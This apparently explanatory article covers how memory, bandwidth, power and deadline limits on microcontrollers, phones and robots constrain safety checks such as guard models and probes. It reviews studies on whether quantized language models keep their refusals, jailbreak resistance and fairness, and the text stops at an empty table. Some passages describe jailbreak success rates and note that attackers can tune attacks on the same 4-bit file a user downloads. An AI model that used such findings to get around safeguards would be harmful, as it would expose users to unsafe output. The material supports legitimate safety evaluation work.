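# How Hardware and Latency Limits on Edge Devices Shape Which AI Safety Techniques Are Feasible

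## What an edge device is and how models are made to fit it

Edge AI means running a machine-learning model on the device where people use its output, instead of in a data centre over a network. The device can be a phone, a warehouse robot, the microcontroller in a hearing aid or the computer in a car. Developers do this to keep private data on the device, avoid waiting for a server, and keep the model working where there is no signal. However, the model has to run with little memory and energy, and on anything that moves it usually has to meet a deadline as well.

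These limits matter for safety because they change both the model and the checks around it. Few capable models fit on an edge device as trained, so engineers compress them, and the compressed model is not exactly the one that went through safety testing. A data centre can check every conversation with a guard model (a separate classifier that labels inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe) or a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer). On a phone or a robot, each of these checks uses memory and processing time that the model also needs.

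### Three classes of device

A microcontroller is a complete small computer on one chip, and it usually runs one fixed program for years. A typical example is Nordic Semiconductor's nRF52840, which is common in wearables and sensor boards. It has 256 kilobytes of working memory, 1 megabyte of flash storage for the program and the model, a 64 MHz processor that draws about 10 milliwatts, and a Bluetooth radio with a maximum speed of 2 megabits per second. Some newer chips, such as STMicroelectronics' STM32N6, add an accelerator for neural networks. The STM32N6 also has 4.2 megabytes of working memory. Networks small enough for these chips can recognise a spoken keyword or an odd vibration in a motor. An 8-billion-weight language model, even at 4 bits per weight, would need four thousand times the nRF52840's flash storage.

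Phones are much more capable, though still far less so than a server. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, put a phone's power budget at one to ten watts with no fan, and its memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can read from main memory) at tens to perhaps a hundred gigabytes a second. Recent flagships have about 8 to 12 GB of memory, some of which is already taken up by the operating system and other apps. Qualcomm's *Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5 product brief* lists support for up to 24 GB, clocked at up to 5,300 MHz. It doesn't give a bandwidth, but two transfers per clock cycle on the 64-bit connection usual in phones would give about 85 GB/s. The same chip can receive up to 12.5 gigabits a second over 5G, but only in ideal conditions, and a phone may have no signal.

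Phones slow down as they heat up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) ran a 1.5-billion-weight model twenty times in a row on several devices. An iPhone 16 Pro lost about 40% of its peak speed within three runs and settled near 24 tokens a second (a token is a word or piece of a word). A Galaxy S24 Ultra lost about 15% and settled near 10. Each phone ran different software, so comparing the two brands is not very informative. The slowdown within each phone matters more, because a safety check that runs in the time available on a cool phone may take too long on a hot one.

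Robots and vehicles carry larger computers with active cooling and a bigger battery. NVIDIA's Jetson modules are common in research robots, and the company sells car computers from the same family of chips. Jetson modules vary widely in memory. Sanyal, Datta and Chinchali (2026), in *LazyWeights*, used a Jetson Orin Nano Super with 8 GB, while Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, used a Jetson AGX Thor with 128 GB. The model shares this memory with camera and lidar data, and Grover, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge*, warn that this traffic competes with the reading of weights. In their example, OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion weights, needs roughly 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, which approaches or exceeds the memory left on the mid-range Jetson Orin NX after the operating system and sensor buffers are accounted for.

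| Device | Working memory | Peak memory bandwidth | Power | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller (nRF52840) | 256 KB | about 0.26 GB/s, on chip | about 10 mW | Bluetooth, often off |
| Flagship phone | 8–24 GB, shared with apps | about 77–85 GB/s | 1–10 W | 5G and Wi-Fi, with gaps |
| Small robot (Jetson Orin Nano Super) | 8 GB | 102 GB/s | 7–25 W | Wi-Fi or none |
| Large robot or vehicle (Jetson AGX Thor) | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 40–130 W | Wi-Fi or cellular, with gaps |
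| Data-centre GPU, for comparison (NVIDIA H100) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 700 W | permanent |

### Why memory bandwidth limits text generation

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processor must use every weight in the model. It multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum. Billions of weights do not fit in the processor's own fast memory, so it must fetch them all from main memory again for each token. It spends most of its time waiting for them to arrive. At peak rates, the Jetson AGX Thor can perform about 945 arithmetic operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, calculated from figures that Xu and colleagues list. Generating text from 16-bit weights needs only one operation per byte.

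This gives a lower limit on the time per token that anyone can work out on paper:

time per token ≥ size of the weights in bytes ÷ memory bandwidth

A model with 8 billion weights occupies 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits. With a memory bandwidth of 60 GB/s, each token takes at least 16 ÷ 60 = 0.27 seconds at 16 bits and 4 ÷ 60 = 0.07 seconds at 4 bits. The 16-bit model therefore generates at most about 4 tokens a second, which is slower than most people read, and the 4-bit model about 15. Patel and Singh do the same calculation for the 4-bit model and get 19 tokens a second on a phone with 77 GB/s and 838 on an H100. The calculation does not use the number of operations per second on a chip's specification sheet.

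Real devices fall short of the limit. On the Orin Nano Super, Sanyal and colleagues found that their well-tuned code used only 40 to 64% of the rated bandwidth. The model also keeps a record of the conversation so far, called the key-value cache, and rereads it at every step. Patel and Singh calculate that, at 16-bit precision, the cache for Llama 3 8B takes about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens of context and 17 GB at 128,000. The cache for a long conversation can therefore take more memory than the 4-bit model itself.

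When a model reads a prompt, the processor takes in all the tokens together, so it can use each weight many times per fetch, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2027) measured prompt processing and token generation in OpenVLA on a desktop graphics card. Processing the prompt took 44 milliseconds and was mostly limited by arithmetic. The six token-by-token passes that followed took 141 milliseconds, all of it limited by memory. A safety classifier that reads a text and returns a single label therefore spends most of its time processing the prompt, while a model that writes out its reasoning before it judges needs another pass for every token of that reasoning.

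A model too large for memory can still run if the phone reads weights from flash storage as it goes, at about 5 GB/s. *Lever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured 93 milliseconds of computation per token for Llama 3.1 8B on a OnePlus 12, plus 991 milliseconds of loading. It cut the delay by a factor of about three on average with speculative decoding, in which a small model in memory drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Speed therefore drops sharply, rather than gradually, once a model outgrows memory. A guard model that takes the last free gigabyte may push part of the main model out to flash and slow the whole assistant, perhaps several times over.

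Mixture-of-experts models ease the bandwidth limit but not the memory limit. They divide their weights into groups called experts and use only a few of them for each token, but all the experts should stay in memory. In August 2026 Patel and Singh knew of no such model that was practical within about 10 watts and 8 GB. The next month Qualcomm launched the Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6, a phone chip that it says can handle mixture-of-experts models of more than 30 billion weights. Triggs (2026), in *I compared Qualcomm's new Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6 chips*, left open who would bring such a model to phones. At 4 bits each, 30 billion weights take 15 GB of memory, more than most phones have.

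Moving data also drains the battery. On the Orin Nano Super, Sanyal and colleagues measured 90.5 picojoules per byte read from main memory. At that rate, reading 4 GB for each token uses about 0.36 joules, and a 500-token answer uses about 180 joules, excluding the energy for arithmetic.

### Deadlines and worst-case execution time

A deadline is the time by which an output is due. An output that misses a soft deadline loses some of its value. For example, a chat assistant that hesitates for two seconds is annoying but still useful. An output that misses a hard deadline counts as a failure even if it is correct, as when a braking command arrives after the collision.

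Current models run far more slowly than robot control requires. Jung and colleagues give a control period of roughly 33 milliseconds for tasks that involve contact with objects, so the robot needs a new command about thirty times a second. They tested four vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. On a Jetson AGX Orin, a low-power robot computer with a power budget of 15 to 60 watts, one run took between 304 and 2,603 milliseconds, or 9 to 79 control periods.

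Most of these models get around the problem by producing a batch of future movements, called an action chunk, in each run. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models in 19 configurations on the faster Jetson AGX Thor. A run took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds, yet 10 of the 19 configurations kept up with a controller that carries out one action every 50 milliseconds, because each run produced up to 50 actions. Chunking makes movement smoother but doesn't improve reaction time. If a hand enters the workspace just after the camera captures a frame, the robot continues its current chunk until the next run takes the hand into account. Jung and colleagues let the robot start the next run while it was still moving, and found that more overlap made the robot faster but could cut task success by as much as 56 percentage points.

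Whether 33 milliseconds is a hard deadline depends on what the robot is doing. Moving late while folding a towel spoils the fold, but stopping late next to a person may injure them, so in that case engineers need a guarantee that the robot will meet the deadline.

To guarantee that a computation meets its deadline, engineers start from its worst-case execution time, an upper bound on how long it can take on given hardware. This bound may be longer than any run they have observed. They derive it by analysing every path through the program against a model of the processor or, less rigorously, by measuring many runs under stress and adding a margin. If a controller and a safety check run one after the other, their worst-case times must together fit within the deadline. Suppose the deadline is 33 milliseconds and the controller can take up to 25. A check that usually takes 5 milliseconds but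 occasionally takes 12 does not fit, because the total can reach 37.

Simple hardware makes the bound easier to find. A small network on a microcontroller performs the same operations in the same order for every input, on a processor with few sources of delay. Some accelerators are nearly as predictable. When Tummalapalli and colleagues ran their model on a Raspberry Pi with a Hailo-10H accelerator, the standard deviation of its generation time was only 0.04% of the mean, though nineteen runs in a quiet room do not establish a bound. On a phone or a large robot computer, heat, other programs and sensor traffic all make the slowest runs slower. Language models are also harder to bound because nobody knows in advance how many tokens they will write. The only bound is a cap on the length of the answer multiplied by the worst time per token.

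### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The simplest method is round-to-nearest. It treats each channel separately, a channel being the set of weights that feed one output of a layer. For b bits it computes a step size Δ from the largest weight in the channel, then replaces each weight w with the nearest whole number of steps, q:

Δ = max|w| ÷ (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

q = round(w ÷ Δ), and the model later uses q × Δ in place of w

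With 4 bits, the divisor is 7. If the largest weight in the channel is 0.70, the step is 0.10, so a weight of 0.34 becomes 3 steps, or 0.30, and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. With 8 bits, the divisor is 127, the step shrinks to about 0.0055, and the same two weights become 0.342 and 0.039. The method's weakness is that the largest weight sets the step for the whole channel. One stray weight of 7.0 would raise the 4-bit step to 1.0, and every weight smaller than 0.5 would become 0.

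Activations also need a number format. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, a common choice for language models because it reduces the data the processor has to fetch while keeping the calculation fairly precise. Microcontrollers more often use 8-bit integers (INT8) for both, since many of them handle whole numbers much faster than fractions. In large language models, activations are harder to compress than weights. Patel and Singh note that in models with more than roughly 6.7 billion weights, a few fixed channels carry activations about a hundred times larger than the rest, and plain 8-bit rounding then severely degrades the model. Using fewer bits always saves memory but does not always increase speed.

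GPTQ improves on round-to-nearest by rounding a weight matrix one column at a time and, after each column, adjusting the remaining ones so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. Suppose two inputs always have the same value and their weights are 0.34 and 0.24, which sum to 0.58. Rounding each weight to the nearest 0.1 gives 0.3 and 0.2, a total of 0.5. GPTQ rounds 0.34 to 0.3, adds the missing 0.04 to the second weight, and rounds the resulting 0.28 to 0.3. The total is 0.6, which reduces the error from 0.08 to 0.02. GPTQ estimates which inputs vary together by running a small sample of data, called a calibration set, through the model. Sanyal and colleagues used 128 passages of 512 tokens from a web corpus. The adjustment does not account for errors that appear only on text unlike the calibration set.

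AWQ, short for activation-aware weight quantization, keeps the same rounding rule but rescales some weights before rounding. It uses the calibration set to find the few input channels with the largest activations, because errors in their weights do the most harm. It multiplies those weights by a factor and divides the matching activations by the same factor, which would leave the result unchanged if there were no rounding. With a factor of 4, the earlier weight of 0.04 becomes 0.16 and rounds to 0.20, which counts as 0.05 after the division. The error is 0.01, compared with 0.04 when the unscaled weight rounds to 0. But a factor large enough to raise the maximum weight also widens the rounding step for every weight that shares that step.

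GGUF is a file format, not a way of choosing values. The format comes from llama.cpp, a widely used program for running language models on ordinary hardware. Its quantized formats split each row of weights into blocks, often of 32, and give each block its own step, so an unusually large weight in a block of 32 makes only 31 others less precise, rather than thousands. Storing a 16-bit step for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model of this kind uses 4.5 bits per weight. The more elaborate K-formats group blocks into super-blocks of 256 weights and compress the steps. The person making the file can also add an importance matrix, a calibration record of which weights matter most. Two GGUF files with the same bit-width label can therefore hold different weights. Sanyal and colleagues chose their values with GPTQ and saved them as valid GGUF files that llama.cpp opens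 without modification.

Unlike these methods, which all work on a finished model, quantization-aware training includes rounding in the training itself, or in a last stage of it. The model computes its answers with rounded weights while the training program keeps a full-precision copy. Rounding has no useful slope to follow, so the program ignores the rounding step when it calculates corrections, then applies them to the full-precision copy. Over many steps, the weights move to values that lose little when rounded. This method requires training data, computing time and access to the training process, which someone who downloads an open model may not have. The additional training may also change the model in other ways.

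Developers mostly judge these methods by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text, and by standard question sets. These measures don't show whether safety behaviour survives, and the evidence on that conflicts.

### Distillation

Quantization keeps every weight and makes it coarser. Distillation starts over with a smaller model, the student, and trains it to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, has two parts:

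loss = (1 − α) × CE(y, p) + α × T² × KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the student's list of probabilities for the next token, q is the teacher's, and y is the token that comes next in the training text. CE, the cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the student gave to y. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match. The weight α sets the balance between the CE and KL terms. The temperature T flattens both lists in the KL term, so that the teacher's small probabilities count for more.

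Suppose there are only three possible tokens and the first is correct. The teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student assigns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With T = 1, the cross-entropy is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.09, so with α = 0.5 the loss is 0.39. The teacher's probabilities teach the student that the second token is twice as plausible as the third, which the correct answer alone would not. This extra information is a large part of why distillation works.

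When a teacher is available only through a commercial service that doesn't reveal its probabilities, developers train the student on text the teacher generated, using only the cross-entropy part of the loss. In either version, the student learns to imitate the teacher on the distillation data, so it has no direct way to learn behaviour that the data doesn't elicit.

### Pruning

Pruning removes parts of a trained model. Unstructured pruning sets individual weights to zero, usually the smallest ones or those whose size multiplied by the typical activation is smallest. It can remove many weights with little loss of quality, but ordinary processors gain little from the zeros because they are scattered. Structured pruning removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. This leaves a smaller model that runs faster on any device, but removing whole components is less precise, and the model usually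 needs more training afterwards to recover.

A compromise, 2:4 sparsity, keeps two weights out of every four and sets the other two to zero. For example, it would keep 0.34 and −0.70 from the group 0.34, 0.04, −0.70 and 0.12. The pattern is regular enough for hardware that supports it to skip the zeros, and Patel and Singh describe the resulting speed-up as predictable. The memory saving is less than half, because the file must also record which two weights were kept, at 2 bits each. Four 16-bit weights shrink from 64 bits to 36, and four 4-bit weights shrink only from 16 bits to 12.

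Developers often combine these methods. Meta made the 1- and 3-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.2, intended for phones, by pruning the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and then training the result using the outputs of larger Llama models as a guide. It later released quantized versions, some of them made with quantization-aware training. A safety test of the original 8-billion-weight model therefore does not measure the effects of the pruning, further training and quantization that produced the version on the phone.

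### When a safety technique is feasible

A safety technique is feasible on a given device if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It fits in memory together with the model, the key-value cache and everything else the device is running. An ensemble of five separately trained models, whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty, takes 20 GB if each is an 8-billion-weight model at 4 bits. No 12 GB phone can hold it.
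2. It finishes before the deadline in the worst case. For a soft deadline a good typical time may be enough. For a hard one, the worst-case times of the model, the check and whatever response the check triggers must all fit.
3. It fits the energy budget at the rate at which it runs. A monitor that reads half a gigabyte of weights thirty times a second would need about 1.4 watts for memory traffic alone, at the cost per byte that Sanyal and colleagues measured. A cooled robot can probably spare that. A phone could not for long.
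4. It has the access it needs. A probe needs activations, and some explanation methods need gradients, which show how the output would change if the input or a weight changed slightly. Neither is a given. The neural accelerators in phones typically run a computation that engineers have fixed in advance, as Wang and colleagues point out, so a probe generally has to be part of the plan before the model ships. A check that calls a server needs a network, and the round trip uses up part of the deadline.
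5. It still detects enough to be worth running after engineers have shrunk it to meet the other conditions.

The last condition is easy to neglect because missed failures are harder to measure than memory or latency. False alarms matter here too. A monitor that checks a robot thirty times a second and raises a false alarm once in a thousand checks will stop the robot almost twice a minute, and the robot's owner will soon switch the monitor off.

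## Whether quantized language models keep their safety behaviour

Researchers test whether a quantized model is as safe as its full-precision original by giving both the same prompts and comparing the answers. They mostly measure four things. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Jailbreak resistance, usually reported as an attack success rate, is how well the model keeps declining when a request uses role-play or another trick to get around its training. Bias is stereotyped or unequal treatment of social groups, and truthfulness is whether the model avoids repeating common falsehoods.

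Quantization can change one safety behaviour without changing the others. In *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026), a build of Gemma-4-31B that stores 2.2 bits per weight refused 5.7 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the full-precision model, yet it avoided the biased option in a multiple-choice test every time. A 1-bit model derived from Qwen3.6-27B still refused 98.8% of harmful requests but lost 7.7 points on the bias test.

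Some answers also change without quantization, because models pick their words partly at random. The sampling temperature controls how random the choice is. At 0 the model always takes the most probable token, and at 1 it draws from its full list of probabilities. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often Llama 3.1 8B flipped between refusing and complying when only the random seed changed. The flip rate was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Random flips can change the answers to many individual prompts, but they partly cancel in an average, so they can't easily produce a large drop in the overall refusal rate.

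### Large losses of refusal with AWQ and GPTQ

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) asked whether a developer can skip safety tests on a quantized model that still scores well on quality. Kadadekar tested Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 7B, Phi-2 and Mistral 7B in 51 combinations of model and format. The formats were GGUF at up to seven precision levels, from 16 bits down to a nominal 2, and 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ. The safety prompts were plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that invite stereotypes or common falsehoods. The main quality measure was BERTScore, which rates how close an answer is in meaning to a reference answer.

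In 9 of the 51 combinations, BERTScore changed by less than 2 points while the refusal rate dropped by 12 to 68 points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the 2-point limit for BERTScore. Seven of the nine were AWQ or GPTQ files, although the study included only 11 such files. The number in a GGUF name such as Q5_K_M is the nominal number of bits per weight.

| Format | Files compared with a baseline | Quality held, refusals fell 10 points or more | Largest change in refusals, as labelled by the judge model |
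|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Refusal rates fell most for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, which dropped 62 percentage points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Phi-2 dropped 55 points with GPTQ, Llama 3.2 3B dropped 21 to 23, and Mistral 7B dropped 12 to 16. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost quality and safety together, which an ordinary quality test would catch. Kadadekar rejected nine of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ files, and by elimination the two that passed were the Qwen 2.5 7B files.

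Refusals barely changed in GGUF files quantized as far as Q4_K_M. However, Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M files after the full set of checks. He treats Q5_K_M as the lowest cautious choice, but does not accept files at that level automatically.

No quality score worked as a warning sign across models. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and each pair correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. The wording of refusals was more informative. Models that refused less often after quantization tended to give longer refusals with more varied openings. A screening score built from such features flagged all ten affected files for full safety testing and put 23 of the 45 quantized files in a low-risk group. However, Kadadekar fitted the score to these same files and advises recalibrating it before using it elsewhere.

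### How much of that loss comes from rounding

Kadadekar worked alone and used a language model, Gemma 3 12B, as the main judge of the answers. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of them, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9%. None of the ten affected files changed category. Agreement was lowest on truthfulness, at 73.8%. No human checked the labels, so a systematic error shared by both models would have gone unnoticed.

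The headline losses seem to come from Kadadekar's search for set refusal phrases rather than from the judge, whose largest change for any GPTQ file was 51 points, compared with the headline figure of 68. A phrase search misses refusals in unfamiliar words, and several of these models had started to word their refusals differently. For Mistral 7B at Q4_K_M, the two methods differed by 65 points on the same answers. The choice of method matters for the smaller losses. By the judge's labels, no Q3_K_S file changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one affected file in that row of the table would fall short of the 10-point threshold. But the worst AWQ and GPTQ losses were above 50 points by the judge's count too, so the counting method can't explain the largest losses.

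The rise in quality, more than 8 points of BERTScore for Llama 3.2 1B under both AWQ and GPTQ, is harder to explain. Rounding adds errors to the weights, and there is no obvious reason why errors would bring answers that much closer to the reference. A more natural explanation is that the models were run differently. The GGUF files ran through Ollama, which by default wraps each prompt in the model's chat template, the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The AWQ and GPTQ files ran through other software, which leaves the template to whoever writes the test, and Kadadekar doesn't state whether the prompts had one. Without the template, a chat model may simply continue the text it receives, and may refuse less often because its safety training mostly used the chat format. A different starting checkpoint, such as one without chat training, could have a similar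 effect.

Running the 16-bit model with the same software and prompt format as its AWQ and GPTQ copies would show whether quantization caused their low refusal rates. If the 16-bit model refused just as rarely, quantization would not be the cause. The GGUF results are more reliable because every precision level ran through the same program.

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, supports Kadadekar's broader point that quality scores can miss a loss of refusals. They studied quantization of the key-value cache, the model's record of the conversation, rather than of the weights, and tested eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed differed by as much as four bits between model families.

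### Stereotypes in open-ended answers

*The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, August 2026) described almost the opposite pattern. Quantized models still refused harmful requests and chose the unbiased option in multiple-choice tests, but 24 to 27% of their open-ended answers contained stereotypes. One prompt came from a landlord with several tenants behind on rent, some students and some middle-aged. The article gives no rate for the same models at full precision, so the figure doesn't show whether quantization had any effect.

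A later version of the underlying paper includes the missing full-precision rates. Ferrara collected five answers to each of 320 requests for advice, stories and posts in eight languages. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the full-precision models endorsed a stereotype in 29.5% of answers (Qwen3.6-27B) and 31.0% (Gemma-4-31B). With Gemini as the judge, the rates were 27.1% and 27.3%. The quantized builds, some as small as 2.2 bits per weight, ranged from 29.8% to 33.4% by Claude's labels, and none showed a clear rise of 3 points or more. The stereotyping is a problem, but on this test nearly all of it was present before quantization.

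Even the direction of the small remaining change depends on the judge. For Gemma at 2.2 bits, stereotyped answers rose by 2.4 points with Claude as the judge and fell by 3.6 points with Gemini. The length limit also cut off more than half of that build's answers. The first version of *QuantiBias* (2026), published in July, had already warned that the trend was sensitive to the judge. Ferrara later found that the Gemini judge was also unstable. When it rescored 150 answers a day later, it dropped 24 of its 75 stereotyping labels and added none, probably because the software used to connect to it had updated automatically between the two runs.

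A second test, in which the models continued 160 articles that open with a stereotype, gave a much clearer result. One article opened with an attack on parents who follow Cheondoism, a Korean religion. The full-precision Qwen model wrote that this view overlooks the religion's humanist history, while the 1-bit model added that many of the children show signs of social anxiety. Ferrara counted an answer as a rebuttal if it challenged, corrected or declined the stereotype. At full precision, 86% of Qwen's answers and 63% of Gemma's were rebuttals.

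At 4.0 bits per weight and above, the rebuttal rate stayed between 1.1 points below and 4.4 points above the full-precision rate. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points in all four builds that Ferrara tested. Qwen only repeated the opening and stopped in 26% of answers at 2.8 bits and 53% at 2.3 bits, which is more a breakdown of the model than a change in how it responds to stereotypes. Gemma at 2.2 bits and the 1-bit model kept writing, and endorsed the stereotype 17 and 20 points more often, respectively, than at full precision. Gemini's ratings put Gemma's rise at only 5 points but also showed a large rise for the 1-bit model. The 1-bit model is a special case because its developer, Prism ML, trained it further to work at one bit.

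These rates are more useful for comparison than as absolute levels. On 80 answers that a human also labelled, the rebuttal rate was 76% by Claude's labels, 63% by Gemini's and 47% by the human's. All 80 came from compressed Qwen builds, so this check doesn't show whether the judges' errors change with precision.

Ferrara also measured the files' actual bits per weight and found that two labelled "3-bit" averaged 4.0 and 4.3, because quantization tools keep some sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. Ferrara tested nothing between 2.8 and 4.0 bits, so anyone who sorted the results by label would conclude without evidence that 3 bits is safe on this test.

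Letting the models reason before answering had a bigger effect on the first test than any change in precision. It cut Qwen's rate of stereotyped answers by 9.5 to 15.1 points, but Gemma's by at most 1.8. Generating the extra tokens takes a lot of compute for a phone.

### Jailbreaks and sampling temperature

Other studies found little harm from moderate quantization, and sometimes a benefit. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, by Prasad and Pal (2026), is the broadest. They tested nine chat models from six families at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), each at up to six temperatures from 0 to 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers. In seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often at 4 bits than at 16. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which started with the weakest safety and whose attack success rate rose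 from 18.5% to 36.0%.

Temperature affected the consistency of answers more than precision did. In the more vulnerable models, the rate of flipped decisions reached 53.0% at temperature 1, even where the average attack success rate changed little. That average can understate the risk when a user asks the same harmful question several times, because the user needs only one compliant answer. Prasad and Pal also tested whether combining low precision with high temperature does more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and for the most part it did not.

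*Compressed but Compromised*, presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2025, found that quantization down to 4 bits even made models more resistant to jailbreaks, while heavier compression made them less resistant. One possible reason for the added resistance is that some jailbreaks are strings of characters that a program has tuned against one exact set of weights, and rounding those weights may be enough to stop the strings from working. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, summarise earlier work by Belkhiter and colleagues (2024) that fits this explanation. In that work, quantized models were better at resisting attacks tuned on another model but more vulnerable to attacks aimed at them directly. An attacker can download the same 4-bit file as the user and tune an attack on it, so resistance to attacks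 tuned on other models offers little protection for an open model on a phone.

A damaged model can also look safer than it is. If it responds to a jailbreak with incoherent text, the attack fails, but the model has not recognised the request as harmful. *The Instability of Safety* suggests this as one reason why the lowest rate of compliance with harmful requests it measured, 3.0%, came at the highest sampling temperature.

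### Bias that averages hide

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked for changes on individual questions instead of in the average. They used 12,148 questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test. None of these questions gives enough information to answer it, so the right choice is always "unknown". One question might mention an old and a young person and ask which one is forgetful. Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion weights) each answered every question five times at each of five precision levels, for a total of 911,100 answers.

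Rath and Maliakkal then counted the questions on which the full-precision model never chose the stereotype in five tries but the quantized model chose it at least once.

| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |

This way of counting exaggerates the harm somewhat. A question counts as newly biased if even one of its five answers is stereotyped, and because the count includes only questions that had no stereotyped answers before, it can only go up. Rath and Maliakkal don't report a second full-precision run, which would show how many questions get a stereotyped answer by chance. The 8-bit column gives a rough estimate of that number, since 8-bit rounding changes the weights very little, and the 4-bit figures are well above the 8-bit ones.

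Quantization also made some answers less stereotyped. On questions where the full-precision model nearly always chose the stereotype, its 3-bit version did so only 71% of the time. But far more questions started out with unbiased answers, so the overall share of stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at full precision to 24.2% at 3 bits. The share of "unknown" answers, which mean that the text doesn't settle the question, fell from 76.4% to 63.1%.

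A developer watching only perplexity could easily miss the new bias in Mistral. At 3 bits, its perplexity rose by 10.2%, but the model gave stereotyped answers to 17.7% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Phi-3.5-mini's perplexity rose by 83%, which any developer would notice.

Hua, Lotfi and Chen, in *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, also found that average scores can hide changes in individual answers. Across 50 quantized models and 13 bias tests, up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased while the average score stayed the same. Answers the model had been unsure about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. This suggests that many of the changes occur on questions where the model was nearly tied between answers, so a small rounding error could change its choice.

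The same quantized model can appear less biased on one test and more biased on another. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B after 3-bit AWQ in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*. On a test that compares the probabilities the model assigns to a stereotyped sentence and its opposite, its preference for the stereotype fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, where 50% means no preference. On BBQ, where it had to choose an answer, its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0. The quantized model also lost 20 points on a test of general knowledge, so the weaker preference may only mean that it had become less certain of everything.

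### Losses outside English

Most of these experiments used English prompts. Al Hakim and colleagues compared English with Korean and Arabic, using Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their multilingual test measures the share of harmful requests that receive a safe answer, and nonsensical answers do not count as safe.

| Model | Format | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | full precision | 92.9% | 50.9% | 57.1% |
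| | AWQ, 4-bit | 93.7% | 45.3% | 56.0% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 93.4% | 43.9% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | full precision | 83.3% | 15.2% | 31.9% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 80.6% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 78.7% | 6.9% | 15.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | full precision | 87.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| | AWQ, 4-bit | 87.7% | 80.2% | 77.6% |
| | GPTQ, 4-bit | 87.0% | 74.5% | 72.3% |

In English, the 4-bit files of Gemma and Qwen scored within a point of the original models. In Korean and Arabic, every 4-bit file scored worse than the original, by 1 to 17 points. Still, the gap between languages at full precision is often larger than any drop caused by quantization. Before quantization, Llama gave safe answers to 83% of the English requests and 15% of the Korean ones.

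The worst losses, those of Llama with GPTQ, may come from a faulty file. The model's accuracy on a multiple-choice safety test also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, a far larger drop than with any other 4-bit file. SmoothQuant, which stores both weights and activations in 8 bits, made Gemma produce only invalid or irrelevant text, yet the classifiers on two English tests recorded an attack success rate of 100%. Al Hakim and colleagues noticed the problem and excluded that combination from their later analysis. Ferrara ran into a similar error when Claude at first labelled some repeated prompts as endorsements of the stereotype. An automatic judge that has no category for broken output can wrongly rate a broken model as dangerous.

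### What explains the disagreement

The studies overlap most at around 4 bits, the usual choice for phones, and it is also where they disagree most.

| Study | Models | Format | Change from full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
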